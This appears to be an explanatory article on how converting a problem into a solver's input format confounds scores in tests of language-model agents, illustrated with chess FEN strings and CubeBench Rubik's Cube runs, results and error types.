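# Format Conversion as a Confound in Tests of Language-Model Agents with Solver Tools

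## What a solver tool changes in a test of an agent

A solver is a program that searches for the solution to a problem stated in the program's own input format. Chess engines are solvers, and so are programs that find short solutions to a scrambled Rubik's Cube. Researchers who test language models sometimes give the model a solver so that the model doesn't have to do the search itself. But the model usually sees the problem in another form, such as a picture or a grid of symbols, and has to convert it to the solver's format. A model can fail the whole test on that conversion alone, and people who look only at the score may mistake this for a failure of reasoning.

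### Agents, tools and solvers

In this field, an agent is a language model that acts in steps. At each step it writes a tool call, a short piece of text or code that a surrounding program recognises and runs, and then reads what the tool returns. The observation is what the test shows the agent about the state of the problem, and the observation format is how that information is presented, such as a string, a grid or an image.

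Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, built about the simplest kind of agent. It plays chess with three tools, which fetch the current board drawn in text characters, list the legal moves, and make a move. The agent has at most ten conversation turns to produce each move and three attempts per turn at a valid action. It forfeits the game if it runs out of either.

An agent without a solver has to find its own moves. In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026), five language models could each call the chess engine Lc0 as a solver. Every call returned the engine's five best moves, each with a numerical evaluation, the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, and a predicted continuation. A model with this information has little need to calculate variations itself.

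Testers add solvers because search failures tend to hide other failures. If a puzzle needs twenty correct moves in a row and the agent fails, it may have misread the starting position, or it may have read the position correctly and made a search error at move nine. The result looks the same in both cases. If a solver does the search, any other faults should show. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give this reason for supplying a solver in *CubeBench*, a test built on the Rubik's Cube, saying that it relieves the agent of long-range planning.

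### The five links

An agent with a solver has to complete a chain:

1. Perceive the state, which means getting a correct account of the problem out of the observation.
2. Convert that account into the solver input format.
3. Call the solver, with the right command, and read what comes back.
4. Translate the solver's answer into actions that the test allows.
5. Carry out those actions, in order and within the limits on steps and time.

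Most tests combine all five links into one number, the pass rate, which is the share of test cases that the agent completes within the limits. If the links succeed or fail independently, the pass rate is the product of their five success rates. An agent that succeeds at each link 90% of the time will pass about 59% of cases (0.9 to the fifth power). So will an agent that converts correctly only 59% of the time but never fails at the other four links. If the testers do the conversion for both agents, the first agent's pass rate rises to about 66% and the second's to 100%. Real links are not independent, since an agent that gets an error message can often go back and try again, but the pass rate alone still doesn't show which links caused the failures.

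Kolasani and colleagues recorded two models that had the same win rate but failed for different reasons, in a test without a solver. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite each played 30 games against an opponent that picked its moves at random. Each model won one game and lost two by checkmate. GPT-4o drew the other 27, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite forfeited them because it failed to produce a valid action within the limits. Both models therefore had a win rate of 3.3%, though GPT-4o could use the tools but rarely finish off its opponent, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite could hardly use the tools at all. Current models would probably do far better, but the problem with reporting only the win rate does not depend on the models' strength.

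The fault can also lie in the test itself. In *GAIA-v2-LILT*, Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker (2026) examined a benchmark of general assistant tasks that others had machine-translated from English into five languages. They note that a right-or-wrong mark on the final answer ignores every intermediate step. In one of their examples, an agent working in German correctly answers a chess question with *Td5* (T for *Turm*, the rook), but gets no credit because the answer key still has the English *Rd5*. After they repaired this and other kinds of fault, the same agents' success rates rose by 10.9 to 32.7 percentage points. The earlier scores were therefore a poor measure of reasoning in languages such as Hindi or Korean.

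### A chess position on its way to an engine

Forsyth–Edwards Notation, or FEN, is the standard way to write a chess position as a line of text, and chess engines accept it as input. The 1994 document that defines it, *PGN-Standard*, gives this string for the position after White has advanced the king's pawn two squares and Black has replied with a two-square advance of the c-pawn:

`rnbqkbnr/pp1ppppp/8/2p5/4P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq c6 0 2`

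It has six fields, with a space between each and the next.

| Field | Value here | Meaning | Can a viewer get it from a picture of the board? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece placement | `rnbqkbnr/…/RNBQKBNR` | What stands on each square, row by row from Black's side | Yes |
| Side to move | `w` | White moves next | No |
| Castling availability | `KQkq` | Both players keep the right to castle on both sides | Only in part |
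| En passant target | `c6` | Black's pawn has just passed over the square c6 | No |
| Halfmove clock | `0` | Turns since the last capture or pawn move | No |
| Fullmove number | `2` | The game is in its second move | No |

In the first field, capital letters stand for White's pieces, small letters for Black's, and digits for runs of empty squares. The block `2p5` means two empty squares, a black pawn, and five empty squares. Castling moves the king and a rook together, and a player can do it only if neither piece has moved before. En passant is a special way to capture a pawn that has just advanced two squares, and it is available only on the next turn.

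For this position, the agent first identifies 32 pieces on 64 squares and writes the FEN string. It then sends the engine `position fen` followed by the string, and then `go`, using the protocol Meyer-Kahlen sets out in *UCI (=universal chess interface)*. The engine searches and returns a line such as `bestmove g1f3`, which gives the move's start and end squares. If the test expects ordinary chess notation, the agent must work out that a knight stands on g1 and write *Nf3*. Castling comes back as `e1g1`, which gives only the king's half of the move. The engine doesn't play the move in the actual game, so the agent must still do that with the test's own tool, and it fails if it only reports the right move.

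The second link is the awkward one because of the last column of the table. *CVChess* (Abeykoon, Kasundra and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes a photograph of a board, cuts it into 64 squares, sorts each square into one of 13 classes (six kinds of white piece, six of black, or empty) and encodes the result as FEN for an engine. The 64 labels determine the first field but not whose turn it is. *LiveChess2FEN* (Mallasén Quintana, del Barrio García and Prieto Matías, 2020) notes that a photograph shows the positions of the pieces, but not which player is to move or whether castling is possible. Its program writes only the first field.

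The picture of the position above fits 2 × 16 × 2 = 64 different strings, even before the two counters are filled in. Either side may be next to move. All the kings and rooks stand on their home squares, but any of them may have moved and come back, so each of the four castling rights may or may not survive, which gives 16 combinations. Whichever side moved last, its advanced pawn may have made its two-square move just now or earlier, which doubles the number again. An agent that sees only the picture has to guess, however well it reads the picture and knows the notation.

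Some wrong guesses surface quickly. If the string has `b` in place of `w`, the engine returns a move for Black and the test rejects it. Others can be mistaken for different faults. In a GitHub discussion from April 2024, *I'm experiencing Stockfish 16.1 failing to respond*, a user found that the engine Stockfish gave no reply to one position. The string gave Black castling rights although Black had no rooks left, and the advice was to change `KQkq` to `KQ`. In a test log, this mistake at link two would look like a broken tool, which is a fault at link three.

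The test by Kolasani and colleagues could give the agent more information about the position than it does. The agent receives a drawing of the board but no history of moves. It always plays Black, so the side to move is known, and the list of legal moves shows whether Black can castle at that moment, but nothing shows White's castling rights. The program that runs the games keeps the complete FEN string of every position. If someone added an engine to this test and changed nothing else, the agent would have to reconstruct that string, partly by guesswork.

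### Conversion, converters and what the score means

Conversion is the rewriting of a known state from one notation into another without changing its meaning. Turning a complete record of a chess game into FEN is conversion, but turning a photograph into FEN also requires some guessing. Some solvers require more than conversion, because the agent must model the problem, which means understanding it and writing out its variables, rules and goal in a formal language. A converter is code that the testers supply to do the conversion, so that the agent no longer has to do link two itself. A converter that also fills in missing fields from the test's own records gives the agent facts that the observation left out.

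Whether a test should require conversion depends on what the test is for. In psychology and education, a construct is the ability that a test is meant to measure, and a confound is something else that affects the score and that a reader can mistake for the construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a language model's capability as a construct in this sense, a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. It can only be inferred from performance on tasks.

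Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) calls the effect of such intrusions on scores construct-irrelevant variance, meaning reliable differences in scores that come from something outside the construct. Irrelevant difficulty makes scores too low, as when a test of subject knowledge has such heavy reading demands that poor readers seem to know less than they do. Irrelevant easiness makes scores too high, as when a sight-reading exercise uses a piece that some of the musicians have already practised. Conversion can work in either direction. An agent that understands a position but garbles its FEN gets too low a score for judging positions. An agent whose training data were full of FEN strings has an advantage that may not carry over to a puzzle with a less common notation.

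Format conversion distorts the ranking of agents when it lowers some agents' scores more than others'. If it lowered every agent's score by the same ten points, all the scores would be too low but the ranking would stay the same.

Messick also warns that what counts as irrelevant is "a tricky and contentious issue". Reading belongs in a test meant to predict performance in a job that requires reading, and the same holds for conversion. A company that wants an agent to operate an engine from photographs of tournament boards should test whether it can produce the string. Errors in the castling field don't help a researcher who wants to know whether a model can see where the pieces stand, so the same score can be sound evidence for the company and poor evidence for the researcher.

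Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 21.1% require answers in a specific format, which can itself be hard for a model. They warn that subtasks can confound the result when they are not measured separately. The problem is acute in solver tests, because a strict parser may reject a string that is nearly right, leaving the model with no partial credit.

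Without a solver, an agent perceives the state, searches for a solution and carries it out. A solver takes over the search, but the agent must now convert the problem into the solver's format, call the solver and translate its answer. Testers tend to consider only the removal of search. On a problem easy enough to solve unaided, an agent could even do worse with the solver than without it. If agents convert almost without error, the solver mainly reduces what the test demands, and the remaining failures mean roughly what the testers hoped. If conversion fails often, and more often for some agents than for others, the score largely measures conversion. A pass rate measured only with the solver cannot distinguish these cases. Testers would need to compare the same agents on the same problems, with and without a converter.

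## The CubeBench experiment: one solver with and without a converter

Gao and colleagues built CubeBench to study how agents reason about three-dimensional objects, and presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In one comparison, three models received the same solver, once without a converter and once with one. When the cube was given as a line of text, all three models solved every cube when given the converter. When it was given as pictures, the converter sometimes helped, often made no difference, and twice coincided with a lower score. The similarly named *Cube Bench* (2025) is a separate test with multiple-choice questions about lightly scrambled cubes.

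### The task and its limits

A Rubik's Cube has 54 stickers, nine on each of its six faces. The agent starts from a scrambled cube and must restore every face to a single colour. One tool turns a face a quarter turn in either direction, so there are 12 possible moves, and another fetches the current observation. The agent calls its tools by writing Python code. Gao and colleagues allow 20 steps and 30 minutes per run. The example configuration they publish with their code also stops a run after a million input tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), 300,000 output tokens or 200 images.

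The agent can make far more than 20 moves in 20 steps because its code can turn faces in a loop. GPT-5 averaged about 86,000 moves per short task with the text string, as its programs tried moves and undid them.

The difficulty of a case is its depth, the fewest moves that solve it. Short tasks have depths 1 to 4, and long tasks have depths 8, 12, 16 and 20. No position needs more than 20 moves if a half turn counts as one, and positions that need all 20 are so rare that Gao and colleagues had to take theirs from an outside collection. They used five starting positions at each depth and showed each position in all four observation formats. Each pass rate for short or long tasks in a given format therefore rests on 20 cases, so one case changes it by 0.05. A full run of 160 cases on GPT-5 cost about $153, so a larger sample would have been affordable.

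The four observation formats are:

- a string of 54 letters, each giving the colour of one sticker
- an image of the whole cube unfolded into a flat cross
- a face view, which is an image of one face at a time
- a corner view, which is an image from one corner of the cube, with three faces visible at a slant

In the face view and the corner view, the agent has an extra tool for changing its viewpoint, and it must combine several images to know the state of the whole cube. Together, these two formats make up the hardest of CubeBench's three tiers.

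### Three agents and what they are for

The Basic agent has only the tools above and must find the solution itself.

The Standard-Solver agent also has a solver that uses Kociemba's two-phase algorithm. The first phase looks for moves that bring the cube to a position that can be solved using only turns of the top and bottom faces and half turns of the other four. The second phase solves the cube with those turns. The solution is usually 20 moves or fewer. The solver accepts only a 54-letter string in its own format, which lists the faces in a different order from CubeBench's string and names each colour after the face it belongs to.

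The Ideal-Solver agent has the same solver with a built-in converter, so it can submit the cube in CubeBench's own string format. Both solver agents get back a line such as `R2 L1 B2`, where the numbers count quarter turns, and must make these turns with the ordinary move tool.

CubeBench uses each comparison to test a different ability. It compares the Basic agent with the Standard-Solver agent on long string tasks to test how well a model plans without help. It compares the Standard-Solver agent with the Ideal-Solver agent to isolate the work of translating the cube into the solver's format. Finally, it runs the Ideal-Solver agent in the face view and the corner view to test whether the agent can explore, assuming that its tool handles both planning and translation.

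### What the agents manage without a solver

Gao and colleagues ran 17 language models as Basic agents, and none solved a long task in any format. With the string, GPT-5 solved 15 of 20 short tasks, and the next best models, gpt-oss-120b and Grok-4, solved four each. A small neural network that the researchers trained on the cube by trial and error also solved 15.

GPT-5 got its result largely by writing search programs. In one published log, it worked out how each turn rearranges the 54 letters by making turns and comparing the string before and after. It then searched through sequences of turns in its own simulation, keeping the 1,500 most promising positions at each stage, and found a four-move solution. The log is labeled "depth 8", which is very unlikely to be correct, because four moves solved the cube and a success at depth 8 would contradict the pass rate of zero on long tasks.

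CubeBench also includes an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure its contribution. The ablation repeated the short string tasks but required the agent to submit a finished list of moves without running a search. GPT-5's pass rate fell from 0.75 to 0.25, and gpt-oss-120b's fell from 0.20 to zero. Grok-4, which had hardly searched before, rose from 0.20 to 0.30. Most of GPT-5's score as a Basic agent therefore came from its ability to program a search.

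The ablation did not include the solver agents, which could all write code. Their scores measure how well a model can write a program that converts the cube. A model that had to convert the string letter by letter might do much worse.

Another experiment shows how an agent can score higher on image tasks without getting better at reading images. Gao and colleagues had each move return a number measuring its progress. With one version of this signal, GPT-5's pass rate on short corner-view tasks rose from 0.05 to 0.50. In one logged corner-view run with another version, the agent searched using only the numbers and did not fetch an image until the end.

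### Results with the solver

Gao and colleagues tested three of the models as solver agents. Each cell shows the number of cubes solved out of 20 short tasks, then out of 20 long ones, so 19 means a pass rate of 0.95.

| Model | Agent | String | Unfolded image | Face view | Corner view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Basic | 15 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 8 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| GPT-5 | Standard-Solver | 19 / 19 | 13 / 14 | 20 / 19 | 0 / 0 |
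| GPT-5 | Ideal-Solver | 20 / 20 | 19 / 16 | 17 / 20 | 0 / 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Basic | 2 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Standard-Solver | 14 / 13 | 5 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ideal-Solver | 20 / 20 | 5 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Basic | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Standard-Solver | 7 / 17 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Ideal-Solver | 20 / 20 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

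These are models from 2025, so the table is useful mainly as a demonstration of what the comparison can reveal.

The string column is the easiest to interpret. With the converter, each model solved all 40 cubes, so none had trouble calling the solver, reading its answer or carrying out the moves. Without the converter, GPT-5 failed on 2 cubes, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 13 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 16. Those 31 failures must come from the conversion or its side effects, such as running out of steps after several rejected attempts.

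The conversion gap is the pass rate with solver and converter minus the pass rate with the solver alone. On the string, it is 0.05 for GPT-5 on both short and long tasks. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it is 0.30 on short tasks and 0.35 on long ones, and for Claude Sonnet 4 it is 0.65 on short tasks and 0.15 on long ones. Without the converter, GPT-5 comes first on both kinds of task, Gemini is second on short tasks, and Claude is second on long ones. With the converter, all three tie. If CubeBench had reported only the Standard-Solver scores, readers would have seen a ranking of how well the three models solve cubes with a tool, even though the differences came entirely from conversion.

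Conversion also distorts the comparison meant to measure planning. On long string tasks every Basic agent scores zero, and the Standard-Solver tool raises the score by 0.95 for GPT-5, 0.85 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 gains most because it converts best, so treating the gain as a measure of weakness in planning would wrongly rank it as the weakest planner of the three. Comparing the Basic agent with the Ideal-Solver agent avoids this problem because neither has to convert the string, and the gain is then 1.00 for every model.

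Without the converter, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17 of 20 long tasks but only 7 of 20 short ones. This is odd, because the string has 54 letters at any depth, the rule for converting it stays the same, and the solver does the searching. If anything, the short tasks should be easier, because an agent that gives up on the solver can still look for a solution of four moves or fewer. CubeBench doesn't explain the difference, and the runs it prints include none in which Claude uses the solver. Perhaps the agent sees a cube that looks almost solved, starts turning faces by hand after the solver has rejected a string, and uses up its steps. The logs of the 13 failed short tasks could confirm or refute this guess. For now, the gap of 0.65 on short tasks is weak evidence of how badly Claude Sonnet 4 converts.

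### Three descriptions of the same gap

The CubeBench paper describes the difference between the Standard-Solver and Ideal-Solver agents in three ways that don't fit together. According to the main text, the difference isolates spatial reasoning, which an agent needs to reconcile one layout of the cube with another. An appendix on what CubeBench measures attributes the difference to errors of visual grounding (connecting what the agent sees with the right symbols) and spatial mapping, "rather than planning or string-format issues". According to an appendix on the tools, the Standard-Solver agent has to convert the format itself, while the Ideal-Solver tool does it automatically.

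With string input, two of the three models show a large gap between the agents with and without the converter. Visual grounding cannot explain this gap, because the agent sees no picture. The explanation in the appendix on the tools is the most accurate, since the two agents differ only in whether they have the converter.

The case for spatial reasoning is better, though still weak. Reordering six blocks of letters and renaming the colours takes no spatial reasoning. But the two formats can also differ in which way up a face is, and working this out by thought requires imagining how the flat cross folds into a cube. In one logged run, the solver rejected GPT-5's first string because of such a difference. GPT-5 had its code try the 4,096 possible combinations of face rotations until one produced a plausible cube, rather than reasoning out the orientation itself. The back face had to be turned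 upside down. The solver accepted the new string and the agent solved the cube.

The CubeBench paper treats this as a remarkable case of an agent learning to use a tool by trial and error. The approach is resourceful, but it also means that an agent can pass without the spatial reasoning that the gap is meant to isolate. An agent with a good grasp of three-dimensional space could also fail because its program puts two faces in the wrong order. To measure spatial reasoning this way, a tester would have to look at how each agent arrived at its string.

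The name of the construct also changed between versions of the paper. The title uses "spatial reasoning" on Gao and colleagues' project page and "physical intelligence" in the conference version. The abstract reports the same results in both.

### What the converter does when the agent sees pictures

The Ideal-Solver tool accepts the cube only as a string in CubeBench's own format. An agent given the string observation already has that string and can pass it on unchanged. An agent given pictures has to read the colours, decide which sticker goes where and compose a 54-letter string, in the solver's format for the Standard-Solver tool or in CubeBench's format for the Ideal-Solver tool. Comparing the two tools on pictures therefore compares two target formats, one of which may be easier to write than the other.

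CubeBench's format uses letters for colours, so an agent that reads the unfolded image doesn't have to work out which face each colour belongs to. The format also doesn't require the agent to rearrange the faces for the solver. GPT-5 solved 27 of 40 cubes from the unfolded image with the Standard-Solver tool and 35 with the Ideal-Solver tool.

In one of those Ideal-Solver runs, on a cube of depth 20, GPT-5 still had to write a program to read the cube from an image. An early version filtered out pixels that were nearly white and so counted too few white stickers. GPT-5 noticed this and corrected the program. The corrected version averaged the colour around the centre of each sticker, matched it to the nearest of six standard colours, and joined the letters in the order front, back, left, right, up, down. GPT-5 then solved the cube. A converter could not have prevented the mistake, which was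 in reading the image.

In the face view, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower on short tasks with the Ideal-Solver tool than without it. GPT-5 solved 17 of 20 with it and all 20 without it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved none with it and four without it. A real converter should not make the task harder, but an agent that has to assemble a string from six separate images might find the solver's format easier to write than CubeBench's. The solver's format is a widely used standard for Rubik's Cube programs and may well be in the models' training data, whereas CubeBench's format is specific to CubeBench. Chance is also a reasonable explanation for GPT-5's lower score, since GPT-5 did slightly better with the Ideal-Solver tool on long tasks and solved 37 of 40 cubes with it overall, against 39 without it.

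For the two weaker models, most of the gaps on pictures are zero, but this is not evidence that they could convert. Claude Sonnet 4 solved nothing from any picture with either tool. An agent that misreads the colours fails even if its string is in the right format, so the comparison cannot detect a conversion problem. With each tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved five short tasks and no long ones from the unfolded image. The solver handles both lengths equally well, so the difference probably comes from reading the picture. A lightly scrambled cube has large blocks of one colour, which are easier to recognise.

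Comparing the Ideal-Solver agent's scores on the string and on the unfolded image gives a better measure of how much the models lose by reading pictures. GPT-5 drops from 40 solved cubes to 35, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 40 to 5, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 40 to none. These drops still reflect the difficulty of composing the string as well as that of seeing the colours.

### The face view and the corner view

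With a solver, GPT-5 solved nearly every cube from the face view but none from the corner view, although neither view shows the whole cube at once. All 240 corner-view runs with a solver failed across the three models.

An inability to explore cannot fully explain these zeros in GPT-5's case. On their project page, Gao and colleagues take the zeros as proof that exploration is the ultimate bottleneck, meaning that agents cannot build up a full picture of the cube from partial views. But GPT-5 also had to change its viewpoint, remember what it had seen and combine the images in the face view, and it did so almost without fail. With the Standard-Solver tool, it even did better there than with the unfolded image, which shows the whole cube at once. Exploration may still be harder from the corners.

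The paper's main text has a more convincing explanation. A face seen straight on is a regular three-by-three grid, so the agent can treat it as a parsing problem, using a program to pick out nine known places in the image and write down a letter for each. This takes little understanding of the cube as a solid object. In the corner view, the squares are slanted and three faces meet, so a program that relies on fixed rows and columns doesn't work.

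The logs that the authors print in support of this differ in solver tool as well as view, so the comparison isn't clean. The successful agent had the Ideal-Solver tool, while the agent in the failed corner-view run had the Standard-Solver tool. The authors also introduce the successful log as an example of the face view, but its label and code show that the agent was working from the unfolded image. That image has the same tidy grids, so the log still illustrates parsing, but it doesn't show an agent exploring one face at a time.

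The failed run shows in detail how a corner-view attempt can go wrong. GPT-5's earlier program was too slow and hit the computation limit, so the agent wrote a lighter one that sampled only every fifth pixel. This left 106 coloured points in the first image, or about four for each of the 27 visible stickers. After five views, the program had not identified the yellow face and had gaps in several others. It filled in the missing face with nine yellow stickers and gave every other unread sticker the colour of the top face. The solver rejected the string because it did not contain nine stickers of each colour. The program then submitted the unsolved cube at step 7, with 13 steps left.

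That run had several problems: the slanted image, the limit on computation, the choice of views, and a program that stopped after one rejection. A converter could not have made the run succeed, because the agent never had a complete set of colours to convert.

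## Carrying out a conversion, and how errors show

Gao and colleagues print the log of the run in which GPT-5 recovered from a rejected string, in enough detail for a reader to redo the conversion by hand. The agent had the solver but not the converter, and it received the cube as a string. It got five of the six faces right on its first attempt.

### From one string to the other

Both formats have six blocks of nine letters, one block per face, with each face written row by row from the top left. CubeBench's order is front, back, left, right, up, down, while the solver's is up, right, front, down, left, back. The solver also uses face letters in place of colour letters.

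Gao and colleagues list the faces of the CubeBench cube in two different orders. Their prose gives up, left, front, right, down, back, which follows the unfolded drawing of the cube. The formula directly below gives front, back, left, right, up, down, which is the order of the string and the one GPT-5's code uses. The centre stickers can show which order a string uses, because turning a face never moves a centre to another face. The fifth letter of the string is the centre of the first block, so if it is R for red and red is the front colour, that block is the front face.

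On this cube the centres are orange on top, yellow on the right, red in front, white below, blue on the left and green at the back. The conversion therefore renames O to U, Y to R, R to F, W to D, B to L and G to B and then moves the blocks into the solver's order. The CubeBench letters in this table come from undoing GPT-5's renaming.

| Face | Block in CubeBench's string | Letters there | After renaming | Block in the solver's string |
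|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 1 | `WROWRGWRG` | `DFUDFBDFB` | 3 |
| Back | 2 | `OOYYGOYGO` | `UURRBURBU` | 6 |
| Left | 3 | `RBBRBBRBB` | `FLLFLLFLL` | 5 |
| Right | 4 | `GYYWYYWGG` | `BRRDRRDBB` | 2 |
| Up | 5 | `WYRROWROB` | `DRFFUDFUL` | 1 |
| Down | 6 | `GWYGWOBBO` | `BDRBDULLU` | 4 |

GPT-5 did all of this correctly and submitted the following string (without the spaces):

`DRFFUDFUL BRRDRRDBB DFUDFBDFB BDRBDULLU FLLFLLFLL UURRBURBU`

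The solver replied that some edges were undefined.

### Why the solver rejected it

A cube has 12 edge pieces with two stickers each and eight corner pieces with three. Each edge piece has its own pair of colours, and no piece has the same colour twice. One can check a string by looking up the two letters at each place where two faces meet. At the edge between the right and back faces, these are the sixth letter of the right block and the fourth letter of the back block. Both are R, which does not match any piece on a cube.

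The eight edges that don't touch the back face are all legal and all different. The trouble is in the other four:

| Edge | Letters in the first string | Problem | Letters with the back face turned by 180 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up–back | R, U | None | R, B |
| Down–back | L, B | Same piece as at down–left | L, U |
| Back–left | U, F | Same piece as at up–front | R, F |
| Back–right | R, R | No such piece | U, R |

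CubeBench's unfolded drawing has the back face at the bottom, below the down face. Folding that cross into a cube puts the top row of the back face against the down face. The solver's format needs the back face the other way up, with its top row against the up face. The documentation for muodov's *kociemba*, a Python version of the same algorithm, shows this orientation in a drawing with the back face upright beside the right face. Turning a face by 180 degrees reverses its nine letters, so `UURRBURBU` becomes `UBRUBRRUU`. With that change, each of the 12 edge pieces occurs once.

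Checking only the corners would not have caught the mistake. All eight are legal in the first string, and the correction does not change them. The back face of this particular cube happens to have U in two diagonally opposite corners and R in the other two, so its corners look the same upside down.

The mistake has no effect on some cubes. Turning only the front or back face of a solved cube leaves the back face a single colour, so it doesn't matter which way up the agent writes it. This is true of 6 of the 18 cubes that are one move from solved, counting a half turn as one move. An agent with a wrong conversion rule can therefore pass some of the easiest cases, and a tester who tries a converter only on those may not notice that it is broken.

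### How GPT-5 found the fault

GPT-5 wrote a program to go through the 4,096 combinations of face rotations (four for each of six faces, or 4⁶). For each combination, the program built the string and tested whether each of the 12 edge pieces occurred once. It called the solver only after a string had passed.

The program at first rejected every combination because of a bug in its edge test. It sorted the two letters of each edge alphabetically but compared them with an unsorted list, so an edge stored as `FU` would not match `UF`. The agent's attempts in steps 3 to 5 all failed. In step 6 the agent noticed and fixed the bug, the program found a string that passed, and the solver returned a solution. The agent solved the cube in step 7 of the 20 it was allowed.

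The agent tried only three of the 4,096 combinations, although Gao and colleagues write that it "exhaustively explored" them all. The code varies the back face first and stops at the first string that passes, so it tried that face as given, turned by 90 degrees, and turned by 180 degrees. Most of the effort went into debugging the edge test.

The run is good evidence that GPT-5 could debug a program and use an error message. It also knew which positions touch in the solver's format, since its table of the 12 edges is correct. The run doesn't show whether GPT-5 could work out the orientation of the back face by thinking about the drawing, because it used the search for that instead. It apparently had the drawing, since code comments in other logs mention a "provided net" (the cube unfolded flat). In one of those logs, GPT-5 correctly noted that the top row of the back face touches the down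 face.

In another log, gpt-oss-120b made the same mistake as a Basic agent and never corrected it. The agent had no solver, but it needed a table of neighbouring stickers for its own solving program. Late in the run it marked its earlier tables as wrong and wrote a new one. The new table still has the back face upside down, matching the up face with the row that touches the down face. With no solver to reject the table, the program ran to the end and printed an unsolved cube.

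### Turning the answer into moves

The solver's answer has 14 moves and begins with `R2 L1 B2`, where the digit after each letter is the number of clockwise quarter turns. It ends with `(14f)`, which is the length of the solution, not a move.

CubeBench's move tool accepts only quarter turns, written `R` for clockwise and `R'` for anticlockwise, so an agent must send `R` twice instead of `R2`. Eight of the solution's 14 moves are half turns, so the full solution takes 22 calls.

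Different versions of the same solver also write their answers differently. *RubikTwophase*, a Python package whose answers look like the one in this log, writes three clockwise quarter turns as `R3`. The version that muodov documents writes `R'` for the same result, and `R` instead of `R1`. An agent that remembers one notation and receives the other may misread a move. GPT-5's solution has no 3 in it, so a program that mishandled `R3` would still have solved this cube but would fail on one whose solution included that move.

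### Types of error and their signs

The mistakes in these logs, and a few others that the two formats invite, fall into six types.

| Error | Example | Usual sign in the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The blocks follow the drawing, with the up face first | Centre letters in the wrong sequence |
| Orientation | The back face is upside down | Correct centres and letter counts, but impossible or repeated pieces |
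| Vocabulary | The agent keeps a colour letter where the solver needs a face letter | Unknown letters, or far too many of one letter |
| Indexing | The agent takes a sticker next to the right one | Wrong length, or a letter count that is off by one |
| Missing information | The agent fills unread stickers with a default colour | Placeholders in the agent's data, and uneven letter counts |
| Answer translation | The agent turns a face once for `R2` | A valid solution, followed by a refused move or an unsolved cube |

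Vocabulary errors are easy to make here because R and B occur in both formats with different meanings. For example, R is red in CubeBench's string and the right face in the solver's. If a program replaces one letter at a time throughout the string, in the order of GPT-5's list, it changes every Y (yellow) to R and then every R to F, including the ones it has just written. The string ends up with 18 F's and no R's. GPT-5 avoided this by looking up each letter separately in a table.

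gpt-oss-120b also made an indexing error, though it corrected this one. Its first table gave sticker 42 as the upper half of the edge between the up and front faces. Counting from 0, as Python does, the correct sticker is 43, and 42 belongs to the corner next to it.

These signs can mislead. An upside-down face and a misread colour can both produce an impossible edge, though a misread colour usually makes the letter counts wrong as well. In the failed corner-view run, the solver's error message covered only the number of stickers of each colour, but the cause was that the agent had never read some of the stickers.

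### Rejected inputs and accepted wrong inputs

The solver rejected every faulty string in these logs, so the agent learned that something was wrong. An accepted wrong input is a faulty string that happens to describe a legal cube, so the solver solves that cube instead and reports no error.

A small example is a solved cube whose right face someone has turned clockwise by a quarter. Its correct string is:

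`UUFUUFUUF RRRRRRRRR FFDFFDFFD DDBDDBDDB LLLLLLLLL UBBUBBUBB`

Suppose the agent writes every row from right to left:

`FUUFUUFUU RRRRRRRRR DFFDFFDFF BDDBDDBDD LLLLLLLLL BBUBBUBBU`

This string describes a solved cube with its *left* face turned a quarter turn anticlockwise, so the shortest solution is `L1`. The agent turns the left face of the real cube, which leaves two faces out of place instead of one. In a log, this looks like a correct call to the solver followed by a failure to carry out the answer. A tester can check for this by applying the solver's answer to the cube that the agent submitted. If that solves it, the agent carried out the answer correctly, but the cube it submitted did not match the real one.

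An agent that kept misreading the cube in the same way would still solve it if it kept calling the solver. The second call would return a quarter turn of both sides, which would leave each side half a turn from solved. That position looks the same when read backwards, so the third answer would be right. An agent can therefore pass the test even if its conversion was wrong.

GPT-5's search could have produced the same wrong but accepted input. Its program happened to vary the back face first. If it had varied that face last, it would have tried all 1,024 combinations of the other five faces with the back face still upside down. On the cube with the turned right face, some of those combinations pass the edge test, and every one that passes gives the backwards string above. A stricter test would not have helped, because that string describes a legal cube.

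Mistakes are most likely to go unnoticed when they follow a pattern and the cube is nearly solved. Random mistakes almost never do. If the six centres are fixed, the other 48 stickers, eight of each colour, can be arranged in about 2.9 × 10³³ ways. A real cube can reach only about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ of these, by the count in *Modified Kociemba Two Phase Method* (Lin, 2023), so a random arrangement would be legal about once in 67 trillion tries.

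Chess notation gives much less protection against wrong inputs. All 64 strings that fit the picture in the earlier chess example describe possible positions, so an engine would not reject any of them as invalid. In a chess-based test, the solver should accept more wrong inputs than in CubeBench, and the logs should contain fewer error messages. The same is true of solvers that need a written model, because a rule can be grammatical but wrong.

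### Error messages, documentation and legality checks

The reply that some edges were undefined helped GPT-5 considerably by ruling out a wrong length or unknown letters and suggesting a test that the agent could program. If the reply had been only "invalid input", the order of the faces would have been in doubt too, and the agent would have had about 2.9 million combinations to consider (720 orders with 4,096 orientations each). A more specific message could have narrowed the search to two faces by naming the back–right edge and its two R's. The solver would find a solution in the same way in all three cases.

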